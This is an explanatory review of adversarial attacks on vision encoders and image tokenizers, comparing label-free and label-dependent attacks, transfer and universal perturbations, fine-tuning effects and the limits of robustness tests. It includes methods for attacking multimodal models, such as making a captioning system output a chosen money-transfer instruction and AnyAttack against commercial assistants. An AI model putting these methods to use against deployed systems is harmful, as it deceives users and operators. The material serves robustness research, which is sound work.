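|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 | 97.0% | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 | 11.8% | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0% | 13.3 | 2.1% | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 | 0.0% | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 | 43.9% | 8.9 |

The patch-token attack came close to the best result on both tasks without using either head. The attacks on a head did less damage to the other task. For example, after the segmentation attack, the small encoder's classifier still classified 40.6% of images correctly. An attacker who doesn't know what the encoder is for, or who wants to disrupt several systems at once, would therefore do better with the label-free attack.

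On ViT-B, the patch-token attack even damaged segmentation more than the attack designed for segmentation. The best possible attack on the segmentation head is at least as strong as any label-free attack, because it could use the same perturbation. The segmentation attack must therefore have failed to find the strongest perturbation.

Neither head attack needed the true label, because Pulfer and colleagues define both as changing the answer the system gives on the clean image. The comparison therefore isolates how much knowing the head helps.

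Across 18 encoders, the two kinds of attack were nearly equally strong on average. The label-free attack was much weaker on MAE and on I-JEPA, which learns to predict the embeddings of missing parts of an image. The paper doesn't explain why. The choice of layer also mattered. Attacking the class token in the sixth of the small DINOv2's 12 layers reduced accuracy only to 91.1%.

The attack also worked on tasks for which they ran no task-specific attack:

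- In image retrieval on photographs of Oxford buildings, mean average precision with the small DINOv2 fell from 67.3 to 1.1 on the medium-difficulty set. With the largest DINOv2 it fell from 72.9 to 7.5.
- CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.
- For PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and captions them, they attacked only the image encoder. CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human ones, fell from 131.4 to 16.4.
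- PaliGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%.

### Do the attacks survive fine-tuning?

A developer may fine-tune a public encoder before using it, while the attacker has only the original. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders for ImageNet classification in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. They computed the attacks on the original encoders, and the table shows the accuracy that remained on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

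| Encoder | Attack | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Label-free | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | Classification head | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Label-free | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Classification head | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Label-free | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Classification head | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection against either attack, while full fine-tuning removed most of the effect of both. The attack on the classification head survived fine-tuning better in every case, although on DINOv2 it had been weaker before fine-tuning. It had an advantage because the fine-tuned models performed the same task as the head used to compute it. An attacker who guessed the wrong task would lose that advantage.

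### Adding attention to the attack

A transformer's attention matrix $A$ records how much each token draws on every other token. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, add this matrix to the attack. For $N_h$ attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism, unrelated to the classification head) and $N$ tokens, they minimise

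$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

where $A'$ is the attention on the altered image and the inner sum leaves out the class token. The product is small when the altered image draws attention to tokens that the model had ignored in the original. The full attack combines this term with one that pushes the embedding away from its clean position, and rebalances the two at every step. (The printed formula for the embedding term would pull the embeddings together if minimised. The accompanying text makes clear that the attack should drive them apart.)

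The table compares its parts with attacks designed for each task. The classification attack, PGD, uses the true label. The budget was 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for the other tasks.

| Task and model | Measure | No attack | Embedding only | Attention only | Combined | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | Attack success | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
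| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-B | mIoU | 45.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Depth estimation, DINOv2 ViT-B | Error | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 2.74 |
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | CIDEr | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 | – |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacks on the embedding suit tasks that depend on the image as a whole, such as classification, and attacks on attention suit tasks that depend on where things are. In captioning, their attack did far more damage than two methods that also use the text paired with each image. Those methods left CIDEr at 88.1 and 98.1. The extra information didn't make them stronger here because they try to separate an image from its matching text, which isn't the same as making a caption worse.

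The two kinds of attack are nearly equal in strength, with the clear exception of depth estimation, where the task-specific attack caused about twice as much error as the label-free one. A plausible but untested explanation is that depth error, unlike classification error, has no natural upper limit, so an attack that uses the true depth can keep increasing it, while a label-free attack only disturbs the features.

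The figures for the task-specific attacks on segmentation and depth match those in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024), which used 20 steps. Silva and colleagues ran their label-free attack for 250 steps, so the tie on segmentation makes that attack look stronger than it is, and the gap on depth is probably larger than it looks. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran a 20-step embedding attack on the patch tokens, which raised the ViT-B depth error to 1.29. Part of the apparent benefit of attacking attention may therefore come from the choice of tokens.

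### Image tokenizers

A discrete image tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer turns a sentence into tokens. Its encoder computes several embeddings for each image and replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a codebook. A decoder can rebuild the image from the codes, and a language model can take them as input.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attack the embeddings before the tokenizer replaces them with discrete tokens. Their attack maximises the sum of the squared distances that the embeddings move. They compared it with an attack that uses labels, running each for 100 steps on three classifiers built on tokenizers. The results were often close, and the label-free attack was weaker mainly at small perturbation budgets.

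The gap was much wider when a language model answered questions about the image. Without an attack, a system built on the tokenizer UniTok answered 73.2% of questions correctly on the VQAv2 dataset. At 4/255, the label-free attack reduced accuracy to 38.1%, while an attack on the whole system reduced it to 8.5%. Even at 16/255, the label-free attack reduced accuracy only to 30.6%.

A likely reason is that a language model can often guess the answer from the question alone, whatever happens to the picture. The attack on the whole system both removes information and pushes the model towards chosen answers, including "maybe" and "word", which are nearly always wrong. PaliGemma's high score on yes/no questions fits this explanation.

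Access to the whole system also gives an attacker more control over captions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could make the undefended UniTok system output a chosen sentence, such as an instruction to transfer money. With the label-free attack, an attacker can make the system describe a different picture, but has to find a picture that matches the desired caption.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images. In one set-up, the decoder rebuilt the image and a classifier diagnosed it, while in the other a linear probe read the codes directly. The label-dependent attack took its gradient through the decoder and the image classifier. The label-free attack pushed each embedding towards and then past the boundary where its code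 changes.

Each score is an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The budget was 2/255 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which equals 1/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokenizer | Rebuilt image: clean | Label-dependent | Label-free | Codes: clean | Label-dependent | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
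| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that, on the same tokenizer, the label-dependent attack breaks diagnosis from rebuilt images, while the label-free attack breaks uses that rely on the codes. The evidence for the first effect is strong, since the label-dependent attack destroyed diagnosis from rebuilt images for all four tokenizers. The evidence that the label-free attack does more damage to the codes comes mainly from MedITok. For UniTok and FSQ the two attacks did similar damage to the codes, and for VQ-16 the label-dependent attack did more.

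They also never ran a label-dependent attack on the probe. The experiment is therefore consistent with Pulfer and colleagues' result that an attack on one task may not harm performance on another, but it doesn't show that labels would be useless for attacking the codes.

To isolate the effect of how far the embeddings move, Loughzali and colleagues ran a control version of the label-free attack that stops pushing an embedding once its code has changed. On MedITok, this version changed 99.3% of the codes, and the AUC after the attack was 0.868. The full attack changed 98.6% of the codes but moved the embeddings about twice as far, and the AUC was 0.239.

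The same contrast appeared with LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that uses MedITok, at a budget four times as large. The full attack left 1% of its answers correct, and one answer described advanced disease in a healthy retina. The control left 98% intact. Distance is a useful guide within a single encoder, although direction can matter more, as in the opening example.

### Encoders trained to resist attacks

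On most undefended classifiers, both kinds of attack reduce accuracy to almost zero, so the comparison can't show much difference. Adversarially trained encoders provide a better test. Kowalczuk and colleagues adversarially trained DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues did the same with UniTok. Both groups used label-free attacks on ImageNet images for the training.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then ran PGD with the true labels, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracy under these attacks at a test budget of 8/255 for DINO and 4/255 for UniTok.

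| Encoder | Test set | Clean | Label-free attack | Label-dependent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, original | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINO, hardened | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| DINO, hardened | CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| DINO, hardened | STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| UniTok, original | ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, trained at 4/255 | ImageNet | 66.9% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
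| UniTok, trained at 8/255 | ImageNet | 58.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| UniTok, trained at 12/255 | ImageNet | 50.4% | 53.0% | 25.6% |
| UniTok, trained at 16/255 | ImageNet | 42.3% | 44.2% | 23.6% |

Label-free attacks are nearly as strong as label-dependent ones on ordinary encoders, but much weaker on hardened encoders. Hardened DINO looks fairly robust on CIFAR-10 under the label-free attack, but the label-dependent attack fools it on almost every image. The gap also appears on other tasks. On PascalVOC segmentation, the hardened encoder's mIoU fell from 51 to 30 under the label-free attack and to 2 under the task-specific one.

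The label-free attack also ranks the hardened versions of UniTok in almost the reverse order from AutoAttack. A developer who relied on the label-free attack would choose the version trained at 4/255, which has the highest accuracy under that attack but the lowest under AutoAttack.

The opening example suggests how such a gap can arise. Suppose training shrinks the first coordinate of the embedding from $3a$ to $1.1a$. The largest possible movement falls from 0.30 to 0.11, so the encoder appears almost three times as robust. But the second coordinate hasn't changed, and the attack on the probe flips the answer as easily as before. Training against embedding movement reduces the largest movements first, which may not be the ones the task depends on.

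Part of the UniTok gap may come from comparing AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, with a single label-free attack of 100 steps. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found a gap of 71 percentage points on CIFAR-10 even when attacks with and without labels both used 20 steps of the same size. Doubling the label-free attack's perturbation budget didn't close the UniTok gap either. Against the UniTok trained at 4/255, the label-free attack at 8/255 left 17.7% accuracy, more than AutoAttack left at 4/255.

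Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to the difference between these images and the ImageNet images used in training. The better result on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, supports this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because hardened UniTok shows a large gap on ImageNet too.

Loughzali and colleagues found a similar weakness after fine-tuning their encoders against the boundary attack. The encoders' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.92 under attacks with the same objective but fell to about zero under two attacks with other objectives, except for FSQ, which kept some accuracy. These results, like those on DINO and UniTok, come from encoders tested with the kind of attack used to train them, so they don't show how the two kinds of attack would compare on an encoder made robust in some other way.

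### When using the label weakens an attack

Some defences work better against attacks that use the label. *ATAC* (2025) describes a defence that estimates which way an attack has pushed CLIP's embedding and moves the embedding back. When attacks relied heavily on the true label, this direction was so easy to estimate that CLIP could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, much as in label leaking. Attacks that used the label little or not at all were harder to correct, and this effect disappeared. Having the label still doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since they can choose an objective that uses it less.

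## Do attacks built without labels work on systems the attacker cannot see?

When a company builds a private system on a public encoder, an attacker can download the same encoder but may know neither the task nor its labels. An attack that doesn't depend on the task is called downstream-agnostic.

The difficulty of attacking a hidden system depends on what the attacker lacks. If the attacker lacks only the task head, label-free attacks on the encoder apply directly, as in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's impersonation test and Pulfer and colleagues' attack on DINOv2. If the company running the system has fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker's copy has different weights from the one in use. If the company keeps its choice of encoder secret, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on other encoders, called surrogates, and rely on it transferring to the hidden one. In the hardest case, the attacker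 has only a few images and no trained model.

The attacker may also not know which images the system will receive. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) assumes the attacker has the test image and can compute a perturbation for it. Without the image, the attacker needs a universal perturbation.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal attack averages a label-free objective over a collection of unlabelled images. In the version that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, use, the attacker solves

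$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

where sim is a measure of similarity between embeddings. Each step follows the average of the gradients from many images, so effects peculiar to one image tend to cancel out.

The attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to output the perturbation. The loss still uses no labels, but its gradient now updates the generator's weights. The generator produces one universal perturbation if its input is fixed, but it can produce a different perturbation for each image if it receives the image as input.

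The first attacks of this kind on encoders date from 2022 and 2023. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted a perturbation that would survive fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changes an encoder's early layers least, probably because these layers detect edges and textures that all kinds of photograph share. Their attack therefore makes the output of the first layer, $f^{(1)}$, as large as possible:

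$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|f^{(1)}(x+\delta)\|^2\big]$$

They computed the perturbations on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and tested them on models fine-tuned for ten other datasets. The table gives average error rates, which include images the models would have got wrong anyway. The last column gives the error rate when every pixel value rises by 0.05, which roughly indicates how many such images there are.

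| Encoder | Best earlier universal attack | Ban and Dong's attack | All pixels raised by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (SimCLRv2) | 59.3% | 72.2% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLRv2) | 69.3% | 77.8% | 13.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 77.7% | 95.3% | 12.5% |

The attack figures are somewhat inflated because Ban and Dong stopped each attack at four different points and reported the best result. An attacker who can't see the system couldn't make that choice. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On ResNet-101, the error rate was 94% for recognizing car models but 11% for recognizing house numbers.

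Zhou, Hu and colleagues trained a generator to make one perturbation with a budget of 10/255 in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023). The generator's loss pushes embeddings away from their clean positions and rewards changes to fine texture, which they use as a substitute for the missing label. They attacked 14 kinds of self-supervised encoder. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 83%, depending on the training method.

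Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of Ban and Dong's attack on six encoders. These succeeded 25% to 54% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for Zhou and colleagues' own attack. Part of the drop may be because Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 images, whereas Ban and Dong had used ImageNet, the encoders' training data.

### Does fine-tuning remove the effect?

Fine-tuning an encoder protects less against transferred attacks than using an unrelated model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transfer better from an encoder to its fine-tuned version than between two independently trained networks.

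Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily protect a model either. In a test on STL-10, accuracy under Ban and Dong's perturbation was 55% after five passes through the fine-tuning data. It had fallen to 29% by pass 19, when clean accuracy peaked.

Pulfer and colleagues, by contrast, found that full fine-tuning removed most of the effect of their attacks. Their perturbations targeted the encoder's final output, which depends on all the layers, including the later ones that fine-tuning changes most. This fits Ban and Dong's explanation, but the two studies also used different encoders, tasks and budgets, which could also explain the difference. Adversarial fine-tuning cut the error rate under Ban and Dong's attack to about 30%, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a defence designed for attacks of this type.

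### Choosing a target without knowing the classes

An attacker who doesn't know a system's classes can specify the target with a picture, such as a photo of a dog, instead of a label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this picture the threat image, $x_t$. The attack succeeds if the system gives the altered image the same answer as the threat image, whatever that answer is.

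Petrov and Kwiatkowska's impersonation attack used the same idea on individual pairs of images. Lei and colleagues instead train a generator $G$ that takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it. With $x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(x)$, the loss is

$$2\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x_t)\|_2 + \|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_2$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small.

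The experiments covered ten kinds of encoder, all ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with classifiers for three datasets of ten classes each. The attacker's images came from one of the same three datasets. Averaged over the encoders, the targeted success rate was above 88% in eight of the nine pairings of attacker and classifier datasets. It was 61% in the ninth, where the attacker used CIFAR-10 images against a classifier of animal photographs. With ten classes, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%, because some images already belong to the target's class.

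The attack also worked on six encoders after fine-tuning, with average success rates of 84% to 100%. Lei and colleagues say fine-tuning barely changed the weights, so this was an easier test than that of Pulfer and colleagues, who fine-tuned on ImageNet.

When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with a single universal perturbation, the average success rate of targeted attacks fell from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9% on the three datasets. A targeted attack has to bring embeddings from many starting points to the same place, whereas an untargeted attack only has to move each embedding somewhere else.

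Lei and colleagues also trained the generator on one encoder and used it to attack others. Average success on the other encoders was 56% to 81%, and the lowest single result was 3.6%. The published averages are higher, at 61% to 83%, because they include the encoder used for training, where success was 100%. The encoders shared an architecture and training data, so transfer to an unrelated encoder would probably be harder. Lei and colleagues don't give a number for the perturbation budget, so these rates can't be compared directly with those of other attacks.

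### When the encoder is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can use several surrogates at once to look for a weakness they share, which the hidden encoder may also have.

Suppose each encoder triples a private feature, which no other encoder uses, and doubles a feature $c$ that all encoders use. The attacker can change the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 and wants to maximize the total squared distance that the surrogates' embeddings move. With one surrogate, the best attack changes that surrogate's private feature, which moves its embedding by 0.3 but doesn't move the hidden encoder's. With three surrogates, changing one private feature gives a total of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, while changing $c$ gives $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. The attacker therefore changes $c$, which also moves the hidden encoder's embedding by 0.2.

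Huang and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale with CLIP encoders. To save computation, each step of their attack uses only a few of the surrogates, mostly those that the current perturbation fools least. With a budget of 12/255, they attacked nine CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates and measured zero-shot classification on eight datasets. They define success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

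| Surrogates available | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Having more surrogates appears to matter much more than how the attack chooses among them. Choosing at random from the same 16 surrogates still gave a 66.9% success rate, although Huang and colleagues credit most of the attack's success to their selection rule.

The same perturbations had a weaker and more variable effect on models that generate text. With 64 surrogates, the quality of captions on the COCO dataset fell by 64% for BLIP-2, but by about 30% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. On one set of questions about images, MiniGPT-4's performance fell by 4%.

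Attackers can also try to make a model mistake an image for a specific other image. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator without labels on LAION-400M, a collection of web images. The generator takes the embedding of a target image and outputs noise. In training, this noise is added to an unrelated image, and the loss falls as CLIP's embedding of the result gets closer to that of the target.

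The attack used a budget of 16/255 and was tested with 100 target images on two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. An attempt counted as successful if the model rated a text about the target as at least partially relevant to the altered image. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, compared with at most 5% and 28% for earlier attacks. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

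The most successful version of AnyAttack may not count as label-free, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it with the help of two additional models trained on ImageNet, probably with its labels. On a task of judging whether a text fits an image, the attack succeeded 44.8% of the time with these models and 17.5% without them, compared with 24.8% for an earlier attack. The attacker's control is also limited, since *VisInject* (2026) notes that AnyAttack can aim for any target image but has no built-in way to make a model produce a chosen phrase.

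### When the attacker has no model at all

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) studies an attacker who has no trained model, has no access to the victim model's training data and cannot query the victim model. The attacker trains a small substitute model on only about 20 images from two classes, including the image to be altered.

An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them and learns little that carries over to other models. Li and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders, some of them to restore images that had been rotated or cut into four tiles and shuffled. The attack changes an image so that its reconstruction looks less like the original and more like images from the other class.

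The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The perturbation budget was 0.1, which is unusually large.

| Substitute model | Labels used in its training | Victims' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 20 images | Yes | 81.3% |
| Plain autoencoder | No | 57.8% |
| Autoencoder that reorders tiles | No | 46.0% |
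| Autoencoder that undoes rotation | No | 45.4% |
| Autoencoder that rebuilds a typical image of the class | Yes | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | Yes | 36.3% |

With so little data, whether labels helped depended on the training method. The classifier trained with labels produced the weakest attack, but the best autoencoder, which also used labels, beat a network trained on all of ImageNet. Even with the autoencoders trained without labels, the attack wasn't fully label-free, because the attacker had to know which images belonged to the other class.

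Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that recognises celebrities, training each substitute model on ten photographs of two people. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.4%, close to the 14.3% achieved by an attack computed on a face-recognition model trained on millions of images.

### Why a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness

A transfer attack can fail because of the surrogate, the model used to compute the adversarial examples, even if the victim is easy to fool. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* explains that adversarial examples tend to overfit the surrogate. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that perturbations computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly against transformers, while those computed on transformers could fool convolutional encoders.

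An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its success on other models. On ResNet-101, an older universal attack caused an error rate of 88% on ImageNet but only 44% on the fine-tuned models. The basic version of Ban and Dong's attack caused an error rate of 37% on ImageNet and 67% on the fine-tuned models.

Ban and Dong explain this by how well the gradients from different images agree. For their attack, the average cosine between gradients was 0.61, against 0.002 for the older one. The average of $n$ gradients of length 1 with a mean cosine of $c$ has length

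$$\sqrt{c + (1-c)/n}$$

Across the 256 gradients compared, the cosine similarity is 0.78 for the paper's attack and 0.08 for the older one, whose gradients almost cancel out. Directions that suit many ImageNet images are also more likely to suit images from other datasets. But agreement between gradients can't fully explain transfer, because the attack with the lowest cosine similarity, 0.0008, transferred best among the earlier attacks.

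Fine-tuning can also undo an attack. Zhou and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning moves the boundary of a class, an embedding that the attack had pushed out of that class's region may end up back inside it.

The attacker's choice of distance measure can matter just as much. In Lei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance gave a success rate of about 100% on all six encoders. Cosine distance gave 100% on three of them, 11% on another and 0% on the remaining two. A tester who tried only cosine distance might have concluded that those two encoders were immune.

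Huang and colleagues' comparison shows how large such a mistake can be. AdvCLIP, a universal attack from 2023, reduced the accuracy of their nine CLIP encoders by only about 3% in relative terms, while their own attack with 64 surrogates reduced the same encoders' accuracy by 76%.

A successful transfer attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that that perturbation didn't work. A tester with access to the weights and the task head learns more about robustness by attacking the system directly. Transfer tests still help estimate what an outsider could do, but the estimate is a minimum, because an outsider may have more surrogates or a better objective than the tester tried.

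## What does a robustness test without labels miss?

Without labels, even a tester who can attack a classifier directly learns only whether the predicted label changes. The classifier's stability is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same everywhere within the budget. Robust accuracy is stricter because it also requires the prediction to be correct. A classifier that calls every photograph a dog is perfectly stable, like the constant encoder described earlier.

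### How far apart can stability and robust accuracy be?

Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $S$ the stability and $R$ the robust accuracy, all as shares of the test set. Some inputs are stable but wrong. If their share is $m$, then

$$R = S - m$$

The share $m$ can't be negative, and it can't exceed the clean error, $1 - A$. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy either, since every input that counts towards $R$ is classified correctly before the attack. Therefore

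$$S - (1 - A) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(S, A)$$

If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 60% stability, its robust accuracy lies between 50% and 60%. It is 50% if all the model's mistakes are stable and 60% if none are.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, prove an equivalent relation, and their experiments help show where real classifiers fall in the range. They searched for perturbations that correct a classifier's mistakes. A mistake that such a perturbation can correct isn't stable, so only the remaining mistakes can contribute to $m$. The table covers three adversarially trained networks at a budget of 8/255. The last column, calculated from the others, is an upper bound on how much stability can exceed robust accuracy.

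| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with helpful perturbations | Largest possible $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.1% | 52.0% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.2% | 28.2% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 47.2% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 28.1% |

On CIFAR-10, helpful perturbations corrected about 81% of the mistakes, so stability approximates robust accuracy well. On Tiny-ImageNet they corrected only 47%, and a test without labels could make the model look more than twice as robust as it is.

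A small labelled sample narrows the range of possible robust accuracy. The tester measures stability on a large unlabelled set, then has people label some of the images whose predictions the attack failed to change. Suppose stability is 60% and the model is right on 190 of 200 such images. Robust accuracy is then about 0.60 × 95% = 57%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the tester attacked only 200 labelled images, the margin would be about 7 points.

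Labels can't make up for a weak attack, however. An attack that fails on 60% of images shows only that stability is at most 60%. Robust accuracy is therefore also at most 60%, but subtracting a clean error of 10% doesn't prove that it is at least 50%. If a better attack brings stability down to 45%, the estimated range for robust accuracy falls from 50–60% to 35–45%. To guarantee a minimum, the tester needs a certificate. If a verifier proves that 40% of predictions are stable, robust accuracy is at least 30%.

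### Attacks that correct mistakes

An attack on the predicted label can push a misclassified image towards its true class. Tao and colleagues found that misclassified images were much easier to push to their true class than to an arbitrary target class, especially on datasets with many classes.

An attack computed from predicted labels can turn a mistake into a correct answer, which inflates the score if the tester then counts correct answers using true labels. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 58 of them stay correct under attack. Of the ten mistakes, two keep the same wrong label, five move to another wrong class and three become correct. Stability is 60% and robust accuracy is 58%, but the model's accuracy on the attacked images is 61%. The tester can avoid this error by counting an image only if the model is right both before and after the attack.

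Somebody could also exploit the effect. Tao and colleagues describe a "false friend" who tampers with test images so that a bad model passes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels classified 9.8% of clean images correctly and 100% of tampered ones. Comparing predictions with correct labels doesn't reveal the tampering, but a stability test with the same budget can. If the tampering changed the model's answer, the prediction isn't stable, because the original image lies within the budget around the tampered one.

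### Changes that alter the right answer

The opposite failure occurs when a permitted change alters what the picture shows but the model keeps its old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such changes for MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they took training digits of another class, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly, and picked one that closely matched the original. They then changed the original's pixels to resemble it as closely as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

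Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested the altered digits on a classifier certified to have 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated examples at that budget, but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with the people on 12% of the handmade examples. The certificate's proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the model's answer will not change.

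Training for stability made this failure more common. At a budget of 0.3, people changed their answer on 21 of the automated examples. An undefended network's predictions matched the new answers on 33% of these, while those of a network adversarially trained at that budget matched on none. The sample is small, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had reported the same pattern on MNIST.

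Tramèr and colleagues explain why the failure doesn't show up in ordinary test scores. Some features predict the label within a dataset without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even under changes of up to 0.4. A model can rely on such features and still score well because the dataset contains few of the odd in-between digits that would reveal the failure.

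No test that rewards unchanged answers can detect this failure. A stability test counts the unchanged answer as a success. The usual test of robust accuracy does too, because it gives the altered image the original image's label. Somebody has to look at the altered image and label it again to find the error.

A better distance measure would help if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could then use one labelled example per class and give each new image the label of the nearest example.

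### Do small budgets solve the problem?

The usual reply is that changes small enough for standard tests almost never alter what a picture shows. The MNIST budgets are indeed about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet, could make an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. These examples support the reply because the changes are larger than standard tests usually allow.

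The reply is less convincing for the most robust models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, then showed people the attacked images that the classifier got wrong. People also got many of these images wrong, probably because an attacker can fool a very robust model only by changing what the picture shows. In these cases the test is too harsh, because it counts a reasonable change of answer as a failure. The experiment didn't measure how often the model kept an answer that people would have changed, because it covered only the images that the model got wrong.

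A perturbation can also make an image more ambiguous without turning it into something else. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the label copied from the original image is then partly wrong. If a tenth of careful labellers would now choose another class, copying the old label to many such images is like mislabelling a tenth of them. Under their assumptions, this noise grows with the perturbation budget and is worse for images that were already ambiguous.

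As evidence, they altered a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted with adversarial changes of 16/255, as networks trained on wrong labels do, but not with random noise, even at 80/255. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody relabelled the images.

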